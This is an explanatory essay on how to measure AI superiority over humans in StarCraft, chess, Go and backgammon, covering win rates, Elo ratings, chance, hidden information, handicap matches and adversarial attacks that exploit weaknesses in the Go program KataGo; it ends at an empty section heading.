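# Measuring AI Superiority over Humans in StarCraft and in Chess

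## What a win rate says about who is stronger

In some games, a computer program can be clearly stronger than every human and still lose about one game in five to the best of them. StarCraft, a computer war game for two players, may well be one of these games, because its players cannot see each other's preparations and a plan that beats one opponent can lose to the next. In chess, the leading programs, or engines, are so much stronger than the world's best players that a human can hope for little more than an occasional draw. How many StarCraft games good humans would still win against a much stronger artificial intelligence (AI) therefore depends on the game's rules as well as on the AI.

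Results from two related games show that a stronger AI can still lose some games. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) reports that the program Obscuro beat the top-ranked player of fog of war chess, a variant in which players see only the squares their own pieces can reach, by 16 games to 4. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an AI that played for two months on the public ranking of Generals.io, a small online war game. The AI ranked first in all ten weekly tables of that period but lost 201 of its 1,147 rated games, more than one in six.

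### A game of StarCraft

StarCraft can refer to either of two Blizzard Entertainment games, the 1998 original, which people mostly play in its expanded form, Brood War, or StarCraft II, released in 2010. In both, each player starts with one main building and a few workers, some distance from the opponent on a shared map. The workers collect minerals and gas, which the player spends on more workers, further bases beside fresh deposits, buildings that unlock stronger units, and an army. A player wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings, but few games get that far. In *STARDATA* (2017), a collection of Brood War games, most losing players gave up with much of their strength still on the map.

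Before the game, each player picks one of three races, each with its own units and buildings. *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft* (Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues) describes the Terrans as versatile, the Protoss as strong but slow and expensive to produce, and the Zerg as weak but cheap and quick to arrive in large numbers.

StarCraft has no turns. Both players give orders at the same time, each to as many as 200 units, and the game advances about two dozen times a second whether or not either player has made a decision. Professionals issue more than 300 commands a minute, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. Fast, accurate control is a big advantage. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) notes that a player with the smaller army can often win a battle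 by handling individual units better.

*Esports World Model Dataset* (Ma, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a median length of 10.3 minutes for 2,320 recent StarCraft II games, most of them between highly ranked players. One game in ten ended within 4.7 minutes, and one in ten ran past 18.5. The averages in *Carefully Structured Compression* (2024) are a little higher, at 11.6 minutes for games between ordinary players and 12.0 for professional games, as expected, since a few long games raise the average above the median. Brood War games tend to be longer, mostly between 10 and 20 minutes.

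A player sees only the ground near his or her own units and buildings. Players call the rest of the map the fog of war. In the 13 games that Ma and colleagues checked for this, opponents could see roughly a tenth of a player's units at any one time. Once a player has seen an enemy building, its image stays on the map and can remain after the building is gone. To learn more, the player has to scout, which means committing units or time to see what the opponent is building.

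The important decisions in StarCraft come early and scouting takes time, so both players have to commit to a build before either can know much about the other's choice. A build is a planned order of workers, buildings and units for the opening minutes. One build puts nearly everything into an attack as soon as possible. Another puts nearly everything into workers and a second base, which gives a large advantage unless that early attack arrives.

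### Hidden information, chance and equilibrium

In game theory, a game has perfect information if every player can see the whole position and all past moves, as in chess. It has hidden information, which game theorists usually call "imperfect information", if the rules conceal part of the position or some of the opponent's choices, as in poker, where players can't see each other's cards. Simultaneous moves also count as hidden information, because neither player can see the other's move before choosing. They are the only hidden information in rock paper scissors. Straka and colleagues list both the fog and simultaneous moves as sources of hidden information in Generals.io.

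Chance is a separate matter. It means a random draw in the rules of the game, such as the roll of the dice in backgammon. An opponent's surprise attack is not chance in this sense, however much it may feel like bad luck to the loser. The two questions together sort games into four groups:

| | Chance does not act | Chance acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing is hidden** | Chess, Go | Backgammon |
| **Something is hidden** | Stratego | Poker |

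In Stratego, each side arranges its own pieces with their ranks hidden from the opponent, and there are no dice or cards. Fog of war chess belongs in the same cell. Generals.io only just belongs with poker, because its only element of chance is the random choice of map and starting places. Backgammon has perfect information by the definition above, since both players see the whole board and every roll so far, though some theorists deny this of any game with dice because nobody knows the next roll. StarCraft clearly goes in the bottom row, but its column depends on details of its rules that come later.

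A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Straka and colleagues, for example, score a game of Generals.io as +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. A pure strategy does not randomise, such as always throwing rock, while a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with set probabilities, such as throwing rock, paper and scissors one third of the time each. Where moves are hidden, a pure strategy is dangerous because an opponent who notices that you always throw rock can always throw paper. Zhang and Sandholm make the same point about fog of war chess, where a strong player has to randomise at least some of the time.

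The value of a two-player zero-sum game is the expected result when both sides play equilibrium strategies, and an equilibrium strategy is one whose expected result no opponent can push below that value. The two definitions lean on each other, and an example makes them easier to hold on to. Score a win at rock paper scissors as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. Against the one-third mix, any throw whatever wins a third of the time, ties a third of the time and loses a third of the time, so the expected result is

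(1/3)(+1) + (1/3)(0) + (1/3)(−1) = 0.

The value of the game is 0, and the mix guarantees that value against any opponent, even one who knows the mix. The guarantee covers only the average result, and a player who follows the strategy perfectly still loses one throw in three.

### Elo ratings

A convenient way to compare results across games is the Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. It is a number fitted to past results so that the difference between two players predicts their expected score. With d for the first player's rating minus the second's, the formula in FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) (FIDE is the international chess federation) comes to

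expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Equal players have d = 0 and an expected score of 50%, and every 400 points of difference multiplies the odds by ten. For d = 241, the power of ten is about 0.25, so the expected score is 1/1.25, or 80%, which is what Obscuro scored in its match against the top human. For d = 800, the power of ten is 0.01, so the expected score is 1/1.01, or 99%. The University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) puts the gap between the best chess engines and the best humans at roughly 800 points.

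The formula predicts a player's expected score, which counts a draw as half a win. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, warns against reading it as the probability of winning, because strong players draw so often. Among equally rated engines, between 46% and 84% of games are draws. A human with an expected score of 1% against an engine might draw one game in fifty and never win. StarCraft games hardly ever end in a draw, so a player's expected score in StarCraft is nearly the same as the probability of winning.

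Even in chess, the formula fits only approximately. Berg found that the weaker side did somewhat better than the formula predicts in about 2.1 million games between human players, and somewhat worse in games between engines.

A more serious problem with using ratings to compare games is that ratings are computed from results, so they cannot distinguish a modest lead in skill from a huge one in a game where skill does not decide every result. If a coin toss decides 40% of games and the better player wins the rest, the better player scores 60% plus half of 40%, which is 80%, or a lead of 241 points. Doubling that player's skill would not increase the lead. Rating leads also do not add up correctly in such a game. If A leads B by 241 points and B leads C by 241, the formula gives A a lead of 482 over C and an expected score of 94%, but A would still score 80%.

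Real games also differ in this respect, though less sharply. By the University at Buffalo estimate, about 2,200 points separate an adult beginner at chess from the world champion, while all the teams in the National Football League fall within roughly 400. Part of the reason is that the league has no beginners. Still, with a 400-point gap, the weakest team would beat the strongest about once in eleven games, and few people would take that to mean the two are nearly equal at football.

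### Four meanings of "superior"

When people say that an AI is superior to humans at a game, they may mean any of the following:

- It wins more than half of its games against the best humans.
- It wins nearly every game.
- It wins nearly every long match.
- No opponent can beat it consistently, even after studying it.

Researchers often call an AI superior if it wins more than half its games against top humans. In a 2016 survey of AI experts, which Korzekwa describes, the bar for StarCraft II was beating the top human players at least 50% of the time. Straka and colleagues call their AI superhuman because it led every table and rating and was significantly ahead of each of the two strongest humans. An AI can do all that and still lose many games. The idea that a superior machine almost always wins comes from chess, where it is nearly right if draws don't count against the machine.

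Winning long matches is mostly the same test as winning more than half of single games, though it sounds much stricter. If an AI wins each game with probability 80%, regardless of earlier results, it wins a best-of-three match 90% of the time, a best-of-seven 97% of the time and a best-of-21 99.9% of the time. Even an AI that wins only 55% of single games would win 99% of matches if each match ran to more than 500 games. So a claim about long matches means little unless it includes the number of games.

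This calculation is weakest where it says "whatever happened in the games before", because people learn from earlier games. An exploitable weakness is a flaw in one AI that an opponent can find and use repeatedly, and that better training could remove. An AI with such a flaw might win 16 of its first 20 games against a strong player and then lose the next 20. Korzekwa points out that the best human professionals have too few of these flaws to regularly affect results, and that nobody wins tournaments by making a top opponent repeat the same obvious mistake. An AI's good record against people playing it for the first time is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against people who have had a month to study its replays.

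A strategy that opponents can't learn to exploit may not have a winning record. In rock paper scissors, a player who picks each move at random with equal probability can't be exploited, however long an opponent studies them. But on average that player wins only as often as they lose, even against someone who always throws rock. Anyone who wants an AI that beats humans and that humans can't learn to exploit therefore has to test for each property separately.

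### The residual human win rate

All four meanings depend on how many games humans still win, so it is better to ask for that number directly. The residual human win rate is the share of games that a stated group of human players would still win against a stated AI under stated conditions. It counts only wins, so where draws are common, their share must be reported too.

A win rate depends heavily on which humans the AI played. AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program from DeepMind, won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking players but could not beat the best player in the world, Scientific American reported. The exact version of the AI matters just as much, since developers often keep training a program under the same name. Straka and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same saved copy of their network throughout the two months of play. The win rate also depends on the conditions, including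 the time limits, any cap on the AI's speed, how much of the map it can see at once, and whether the humans have had a chance to study it. As an example of how conditions can make a comparison less clear, Korzekwa notes that in most of its early matches AlphaStar could see everything outside the fog at once, while its opponents had to move a camera around the map.

Even a properly stated win rate does not show why the humans won. Some of their wins may be ones that no AI could prevent, because hidden information or chance will sometimes favour the weaker side. Such wins would set a minimum human win rate. Others may come from a flaw that an update could remove.

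The Generals.io results are an example of a fully reported win rate. Human players rated 100 or higher on the public ranking won 48 of 158 games (30%) against one fixed version of the AI. These were rated one-on-one games at the site's normal pace of two moves a second. Players rated below 80 won 12% under the same conditions.

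## Why chess and Go engines almost never lose to people

For chess, the same figure would be close to zero even if the humans were the ten best players in the world. This is partly because of the large gap in skill and partly because of the rules. Chess has no hidden information and no element of chance, so a weaker player can rarely win unless the stronger player makes mistakes.

### Working backwards from the end

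In a much smaller game of the same kind, two players share a pile of counters and take turns removing one or two, and whoever takes the last counter wins. We can work out who should win by starting with the smallest piles. A player facing one or two counters takes them all and wins. A player facing three has to leave one or two, so the opponent wins. A player facing four takes one, and a player facing five takes two, because either move leaves the opponent with the losing pile of three.

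Game theorists call this method backward induction. It starts from finished games and works back one move at a time, giving each position the best result that the player to move can still reach if the opponent also plays as well as possible. Each position therefore has a fixed value, regardless of who the opponent is or what they plan. A player who starts with five counters wins by always leaving a multiple of three. This is a pure strategy, as is always throwing rock, but the player can safely announce it beforehand because no reply beats it.

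The method also applies to chess, a far bigger game, because the rules end a game in a draw after enough repetition or enough moves without a capture or a pawn move. Every chess position is therefore, in principle, a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move, but there are too many positions for anyone to label them all. Most experts expect the starting position to be a draw, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a perfect player would never lose with either colour, even to an opponent who knew all its replies in advance.

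Unlike chess, Go has practically no draws. Black moves first, so White gets extra points, called komi, in compensation. Nate Morse, a Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed in *Go Lives*, puts the fair amount at about 7.5. The half point prevents ties, although some rule sets void games with rare repeating positions. One player therefore starts in a losing position and can win only if the other makes an error. Nobody knows for certain which colour starts behind, but it hardly matters when an engine plays a human, because the human will soon make an error.

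In chess and Go, the value of a position already assumes that the player to move will make the best move, so a move can only maintain that value or lower it. A human who starts from a drawn or lost position can therefore get a better result only if the engine makes a mistake and the human doesn't then give back the gain.

### How small errors add up

Engines do make mistakes. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on endgame puzzles for which an exact solver can find the best moves, and reports that KataGo had trouble competing with the solver. Morse guesses that over a whole game a perfect player would gain less than 14 points on KataGo, and perhaps less than 7.5. Humans lose more than that, partly through visible mistakes of about three points but mostly, Morse says, through slips of a fifth of a point or less, which are too small for anyone to call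 mistakes.

A simple model shows why these slips decide so many games. Suppose that in each pair of moves, one by each player, the engine gains m points on average, and that the actual gain varies around this average with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of s. If the pairs are independent, then after n of them the engine's lead is nm on average, but its spread is only s√n. The ratio of the lead to the spread is therefore

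m√n / s,

which keeps growing as the game goes on. With m = 0.3 and s = 1, the human does better than the engine in 38% of single pairs. Over 110 pairs, about the length of a full game, the engine gains 33 points on average with a spread of 10.5. From an even start, the human would finish ahead in about one game in 1,200. If the engine's edge were half as large, the human would win about one in 17.

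These numbers are invented, and real errors are less regular. A player who misreads a fight can lose 30 points in one move. The model's weakest assumption is that an opponent can't steer the engine towards positions it plays badly. Still, the model explains how a moderate advantage on each move can make winning the game nearly certain, even if the engine is far from perfect.

In chess, errors add up in much the same way, but a player can be slightly worse for a whole game and still draw, whereas a Go player who finishes half a point behind loses.

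The last known human win against a leading chess engine under normal tournament conditions was Ruslan Ponomariov's over Fritz in November 2005. A year later the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, drew four games and lost two against Deep Fritz, so all his points came from draws. Andrew Tang, a grandmaster known for very fast chess, scored 4 points out of 44 against an early version of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, three from six draws and one from a win, according to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*. That score corresponds to an Elo gap of 400 points, about half the estimated gap between today's best engines and the best humans.

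Serious matches without a handicap have since become rare, so there is little recent evidence of how often a top grandmaster could draw. The figure of one game in fifty is therefore an extrapolation from ratings.

In Go, Lee Sedol beat DeepMind's program AlphaGo in the fourth game of their match on 13 March 2016, as Reuters reported in Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016). This is the last known win by a professional over the strongest program of its day in a formal match without a handicap. Lee lost the other four games, and Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, lost all three of his games against AlphaGo in 2017. In December 2019 Lee ended his career with a match against HanDol, a Korean program not widely considered the world's strongest. The Korea Times (2021) reports that Lee won the first game, which he started with a two-stone advantage, and lost the next day's game,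 which had no handicap.

### Handicaps as a measure

Once humans lose every game, the win rate no longer measures how far ahead the engine is. Players have long dealt with this by giving the weaker side a head start and looking for the size that makes the match even.

In Go, the weaker player usually gets a head start of extra stones. With a two-stone handicap, Black places two stones before White's first move, and White gives up most of the komi. Morse values this at about 18 points. In the model above, 18 points would cut the engine's average winning margin from 33 to 15, and the human would win about one game in 13 instead of one in 1,200. At that rate, a few dozen games could roughly measure the engine's advantage. Professionals play such games online against FineArt, a strong Chinese program, and win about one in ten by Morse's estimate.

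In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with this handicap. Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报.

Shin lost the first game on 17 July, resigning after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, in the Korean daily Segye Ilbo). KataGo's third move was very unusual. According to Morse's account of Shin's interview, Shin thought it was meant to cause problems for a human, played too cautiously, then overcorrected and started a fight in the centre.

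In the second game, on 19 July, Shin chose a long opening sequence that professionals have memorised in detail. It fills a whole corner of the board, which left KataGo less space to catch up. KataGo counter-attacked in the middle of the game, and Shin told reporters that the game had seemed lost for a while, but Shin won by 4.5 points. The deciding game, on 21 July, had no big fight. Shin won it by 11.5 points, according to a report from the Korean news agency Yonhap cited in 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin had started about 18.5 points ahead and gave back only 7, and Morse thinks Shin gave up some of those deliberately to keep the position simpler.

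Yonhap noted that before the match, people in the Go world thought even one win would be a success for Shin. If Shin's chance in each game had been one in ten, as it is for professionals against FineArt, the probability of winning at least two games out of three would have been under 3%. Shin's chance was therefore probably better than that, but the conditions may explain much of the difference. The FineArt games are casual and allow a minute a move. KataGo also has a more aggressive handicap mode, whose networks learned by playing with deep search against copies with shallow search. Morse believes that the organisers had turned this mode off and that KataGo could have won the second game with it on. The sponsors plan to use stronger settings next year.

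In chess, the stronger side gives odds by starting without a piece. A few years ago grandmasters could count on winning if the engine gave them a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM David Navara* (2024) lists four matches from 2020 to 2022 in which grandmasters beat versions of the engine Komodo, by scores such as 5–1 and 4–2, with 15 minutes a player plus ten seconds a move. Then the Leela project began to train networks specially for odds games. Against one of these, the American grandmaster Awonder Liang won one game, drew seven and lost six at knight odds, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). All six losses came in the ten games that Liang played at three minutes plus two seconds a move. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, lost a knight-odds blitz match 14–2. Given a rook instead, Nakamura still lost, with two wins, five draws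 and seven losses, as Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reported. (Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs these odds programs on home computers, so most of the published results come from the engine's side.)

The handicap that makes a match even depends heavily on the time limit. In January 2025, Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster well below Nakamura's level, led Leela 4–3 with one game left in an eight-game slow match at knight odds, according to a post by Kaufman in Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. The effect of the time limit is even clearer at rook odds. In blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. In November 2025 it played much weaker opponents, with an average rating of 2166, who had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, playing at blitz speed in up to 12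 games at once. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) calculates Leela's performance rating from these results as 2909 in the blitz games and 2321 in the slow ones.

Kaufman used the engine Stockfish to score the accuracy of people's moves in slow games they played with an extra rook. No human won with a score below 97%, and some lost with scores above 90%. Typically the human's advantage shrank slowly until one serious error made the game close, and a few smaller errors then lost it. Kaufman estimates that in slow games a player needs a rating of about 2400 to break even with an extra rook and about 2600 with an extra knight. By that estimate, the world's leading players, rated above 2700, would still be favourites in a slow match with an extra knight.

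In blitz, most masters score worse than Leela even when they receive very large odds. In early 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win a 30-game series in which Leela started without its queen and the human without one knight. The project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters and at least nine international masters failed. Only Jeffery Xiong, rated above 2700 at blitz, finished ahead, by 20 to 14. Beating Leela generally took more than 70 moves. Draws were fairly easy to get, because Leela would usually allow a repetition when far behind, but they did not help anyone win the prize.

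Handicap games do not measure quite the same skill as level games. Backward induction labels every move in a lost position a loss, so a perfect player that used only those labels would have no reason to prefer a difficult defence to an immediate defeat. To win after starting without a rook, an engine has to choose moves that people are likely to answer badly. Some of the improvement at knight odds since 2022 therefore reflects training for that task, and engines may have gained less in ordinary chess over the same period.

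### Superhuman programs with exploitable weaknesses

Players far weaker than Shin had already beaten KataGo repeatedly without a handicap, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* described him as the first human to defeat it.

They were copying a method that a computer had found. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves, but the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of those games. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could query that network on any position but had no access to its inner workings. The researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it up to stronger ones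 as it began to win.

The first adversary exploited a loophole in the scoring by leading KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules in use. This worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing at the wrong time, and trained again.

The second adversary exploited a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captured the whole group, which KataGo failed to predict. The adversary won well over 90% of games against KataGo when KataGo used enough search to be much stronger than any human. It still won most games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

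The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but ordinary amateurs beat the adversary. Ratings cannot represent this non-transitive cycle because they give each player a single number, which always puts the players in one order. Wang and colleagues also found that human experts could learn the ring method and use it without computer help to beat several superhuman programs consistently. The human win rate against the same program could therefore be close to zero for the world's best player, playing normally, and very high for a much weaker player who knew the method.

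None of this contradicts backward induction, which proves that an unbeatable way of playing exists from any drawn or won position, but not that a program has found it. Game theorists measure the shortfall as exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent could expect to win against a given player than against perfect play. Nobody can compute it exactly for a program playing full-sized Go, but any adversary's results against the program set a minimum. A program can be very strong against everyone it has met and still be highly exploitable, because playing against itself mostly removes the weaknesses that come up in those games. Perfect information removes luck from a game but not exploitable weaknesses, so a human win over a strong AI in StarCraft need not come from hidden information.

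KataGo's developers have since trained it on the ring positions, and Morse says the known attack, which Shin did not use, no longer works. But Wang and colleagues had already found that the underlying weakness remained after a first round of such training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three kinds of defence, and newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring attack. Morse also expects that many other weaknesses exist. The ring attack became famous because people could understand it, and the remaining weaknesses may be too complicated for anyone to use in a game.

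## How much chance the rules of StarCraft contain

Both StarCraft games have chance as well as hidden information, so strictly speaking they belong in the same category as poker. But most of the random effects are small, such as a slight variation in how soon a soldier can fire again. A match is hard to predict mostly because the players' choices are hidden.

### Maps and starting positions

On the public ranking, called the ladder, each player can rule out a few maps from a short list, and the system draws one of those left. In tournaments, the players usually take turns removing or picking maps. Some layouts suit one race better than another, but both players know the map before they give their first order.

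The game assigns the starting positions at random. StarCraft II maps for serious play now nearly always have two starting positions with matching surroundings, so each player knows where the opponent starts and the random assignment makes almost no difference.

Brood War maps often have three or four starting positions. Liquipedia's *Proving Grounds* describes a 1998 ladder map with four. The draw of starting positions can also change the distance between the players, as it does greatly on the map in Liquipedia's *Nightfall*. On another old map, described in Liquipedia's *Holy Ground*, artillery on nearby high ground can hit the main building at only one of the three starting positions. Blizzard did not intend these last two maps for ladder play, and the makers of competitive maps try to avoid such flaws.

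Even on a fair map with four starting positions, a single scout has only a one in three chance of finding the opponent at the first position it checks. If the opponent is preparing an early attack, finding out late can lose the game. This scouting luck is probably the most important element of chance in Brood War. A player can reduce its effect by sending a second scout or choosing a safer build, but both have drawbacks.

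### Chance in Brood War battles

In Brood War, ranged units often miss targets on higher ground or under trees. *High Ground and Cover*, in Blizzard's own guide to the game, puts the chance of a hit at 70%. *Chance to Hit*, on StarCraft AI, a site for people who write StarCraft programs, puts it at 53.125% and calls the usual figure a mistake. The lower figure is probably right. It is exactly 136/256, and the site also gives ranged shots on level ground a 1 in 256 chance of missing, so both numbers look as if they come from the game's code. Melee units never miss.

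With a 53% chance to hit, ten shots uphill produce 5.3 hits on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6, so luck can easily give the attacker 30% more or fewer hits in a small fight. A hundred shots produce 53 hits with a standard deviation of 5, which is less than 10% of the average. The average penalty is not luck, because a player who attacks uphill knows that nearly half the shots will miss and can bring a larger army or attack somewhere else.

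The time between attacks also varies. According to StarCraft AI's *Abilities and Bullets*, the game adds a random number between −1 and +2 frames to each unit's normal delay. A frame is one step of the game's clock, about 1/24 of a second. A marine, the basic Terran soldier, waits 14 to 17 frames between shots. Over 20 shots, the typical variation is about 5 frames in 310, or less than 2%. If two identical marines start shooting at each other at the same moment, these random differences can decide which one dies, but in a battle between armies they mostly average out.

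Some units attack less regularly. *marine rate of fire* (2023), a forum discussion that draws on a reconstruction of the game's code, describes the case of the ultralisk, a huge Zerg unit whose attack animation lasts 15 frames. If the game draws a delay of 14, the ultralisk is still finishing its last attack when its next one is due, and has to wait until frame 23. Units with orders to hold their position also choose at random between equally important targets. One contributor points out that such small differences can lead to many different battles. Chance can therefore decide a fight between nearly equal armies, and sometimes the game, but it will seldom save a player whose army is much smaller.

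### Chance in StarCraft II battles

In StarCraft II, shots at units on high ground do not miss at random. As *another look at high ground advantage* explains, units below cannot shoot at units above until their own side can see those units, and after that the height difference gives neither side an advantage.

Small random delays between attacks remain. *weapon attack mechanic*, a discussion among mapmakers, describes how the map editor sets a minimum and a maximum for these delays. For almost all units the range is again −1 to +2 steps of the game's clock, so the longest extra wait is about a tenth of a second. The game also processes the events within each step in a random order. This order rarely matters, but if two high templar, a kind of Protoss spellcaster, cast a damaging spell on each other in the same step, it determines whose spell takes effect first.

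*AI and Wargaming* (2020) lists StarCraft II among games with "random damage". The term is misleading, because a given shot does fixed damage and only its timing is random.

### Is StarCraft a random game?

*Multi-platform Version of StarCraft* (2018) calls games of this kind "typically nondeterministic" and says that actions sometimes fail by chance. This is true of uphill shots in Brood War but of very little in StarCraft II. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) instead classifies StarCraft by its hidden information, which describes both games better.

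*AI and Wargaming* notes that a partial view of the game has effects similar to those of chance. The difference is that a player can scout an opponent's base but has no way to see the next random number.

Researchers could measure how much the random draws matter. Each StarCraft II game starts from a random seed, a number that determines all its later draws. If two programs played many games from each of several seeds, any real difference in win rates between seeds would come from the game's own chance. Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025), in *Seeding for Success*, did this for tabletop games, with 200 seeds per game and 1,000 plays of each seed. The seed often nearly decided the result in poker but made little difference in Dominion, a card game in which players build their own decks. Its effect on games between two StarCraft II programs of unequal strength would probably be closer to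 that in Dominion than in poker.

### How chance limits the stronger player

Suppose that a fair coin settles a fraction L of all games, whatever the players do, and that the human wins a fraction e of the rest. The human then wins

L/2 + (1 − L)e

of all games. With L = 10% and e = 1%, this is 5% + 0.9% = 5.9%. The AI's lead is then about 480 Elo points, although it would be about 800 without the coin. If the AI improves until e is zero, the human still wins 5%, and the lead stops growing at about 510 points. No gain in skill can push the human win rate below L/2 unless it also reduces L.

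In real games it often does. Chance in StarCraft mostly affects the outcome of fights that were already close, and a much stronger player can avoid close fights by arriving with a larger army, staying off the low ground and scouting early. L therefore depends on the two players as well as the rules, and in StarCraft it should shrink as the skill gap between them grows. Nobody knows its value for any particular AI and group of humans.

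Better play by both sides can also make chance matter more, because a player who does not know how to use a good dice roll gains little from it. When Goodman and colleagues first tested Catan, a board game with dice and a random map, the random seed seemed to have no effect on who won, which contradicted earlier research and players' experience. They suspected that their programs were too weak and tested the game again with better ones.

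### Backgammon

In backgammon, both players see the whole board but roll two dice before each move, and the stronger player can do much less to limit the effect of chance. The best programs play almost perfectly, so people use them to grade human play. Free Range Stats' *Skill v luck in determining backgammon winners* (2016) explains the usual error rating, the average value a player gives away per decision, multiplied by 500. The grading program scores 0 by definition, and world-class players consistently score below 5. eXtreme Gammon's *Neil Kazaross vs. Gary Bauer* gives Kazaross a rating of 1.87 for a match that ended 17 to 8.

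Backgammon players usually play matches, which are series of games that end when someone reaches a set number of points. Chow (2023) describes a study of about 19,000 matches to between 5 and 17 points, in which the stronger player's chance of winning, in per cent, was roughly

50.32 + 2.23 × (difference in error rating).

By this formula, a perfect program would win only 55% of matches against a human with an error rating of 2 and 61% against one with a rating of 5, so world-class humans would win about 39% to 45% of matches. The formula is for matches between players on one website, so applying it to a perfect program is an extrapolation, and Chow suspects that the study may have calculated the error ratings wrongly. But the estimate is consistent with one player's report, which Chow also mentions, of winning 40% of five-point matches against the program GNU Backgammon.

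Single games should be even closer than matches. If a five-point match works roughly like a best-of-three, the same humans would win 42% to 47% of single games. Against the better of them, the program would need to play several hundred games to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead. The study found that match length, from 5 to 17 points, made no difference, even though a longer match should favour the better player.

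Match length clearly matters when the gap in skill is large. Free Range Stats estimates that a master beats a beginner in about 75% of single games but in nearly all matches to 11 points or more. If the beginner wins only with help from the dice, then e is zero and L is about 50% in the formula for chance. World-class humans win more often against programs than the beginner does against the master because they also play nearly as well as the programs.

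Chance also keeps ratings close together. According to GNU, its backgammon program is rated about 2100 on an internet server where everyone starts at 1500, which at best places it in the top five of more than 6,000 players. A chess engine that good would be rated hundreds of points above everyone else. Weaker programs can benefit from the dice too. BKG 9.8 beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1 in 1979, according to *Backgammon AI*, but a match that short is weak evidence of which was stronger.

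### Measuring luck and skill

Free Range Stats analysed about 650 of its author's own backgammon matches and found that luck with the dice alone predicted 97.9% of the results, while the difference in error rating alone predicted 65%. Any measure of luck depends on who is playing, because the dice decide everything between two equally good players but much less between a master and a beginner. The 97.9% figure therefore does not mean that backgammon in general is 98% luck.

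Peter Duersch, Marco Lambrecht and Jörg Oechssler, economists at Heidelberg University, compared games by the spread of their players' Elo ratings. Lambrecht (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of Poker*, explains the method. After each game a player's rating changes by

k × (actual score − expected score),

and the researchers choose the k that gives the most accurate predictions for that game. The more chance a game contains, the closer together the ratings stay.

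Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020) found a standard deviation of over 170 points for chess and no more than 30 for poker and the German card game skat. When the researchers replaced every other chess result with a coin toss to simulate a game that is half luck, the standard deviation fell to 45. By this standard, both card games contain more luck than skill. Edelkamp (2021) adds in *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* that skat was level with backgammon, and that poker was about as predictable as chess with three quarters of its results replaced.

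*Finding Noble Uncertainty, A Study of Uncertainty* calls the benchmark arbitrary, because weaker players sometimes win at ordinary chess too. The spread of ratings also shrinks by more than the coin tosses alone would explain. A player 170 points ahead wins about 73% of ordinary games. If coin tosses replaced half of those games, the player would win 61%, which corresponds to a lead of about 80 points. The measured spread is much lower, at 45 points, probably because the best k is smaller when results are noisy, which keeps everyone's rating near the starting value. The method may therefore overstate the role of chance in games that contain a lot of it.

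Another measure is the skill chain, from the book *Characteristics of Games* by Elias and co-authors. *Ludometrics* (Gilbert and Wells, 2018) describes it as the longest possible line of players in which each wins at least 60% of games against the next, and suggests 10 to 15 players for chess and two or three for the dice game Yahtzee. *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (The Gammon Press, 2014) uses a 75% win rate and gets 40 for Go, 14 for chess and 8 for backgammon, but it counts a whole 25-point backgammon match as one contest, to match the length of a tournament chess game.

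These are rough guesses. A 60% win rate corresponds to about 70 Elo points, so the 2,200 points between a beginner and the world champion in chess would allow a chain of about 30. The length also depends on the population, since a game that few people have studied will have a short chain even if it involves little luck. The spread of ratings depends on the population too. Lambrecht found a slightly narrower spread in high-stakes fast poker than in medium-stakes fast poker, perhaps because people who play for more money are more alike in skill.

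Neither measure can separate chance from hidden choices. Gilbert and Wells deliberately count both as luck, because otherwise rock paper scissors would count, like chess, as a game with no luck. If StarCraft ratings were close together, the cause could be random draws, players guessing wrongly about each other's builds, or a group of players with similar skill.

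## Why hidden information makes even optimal play lose some games

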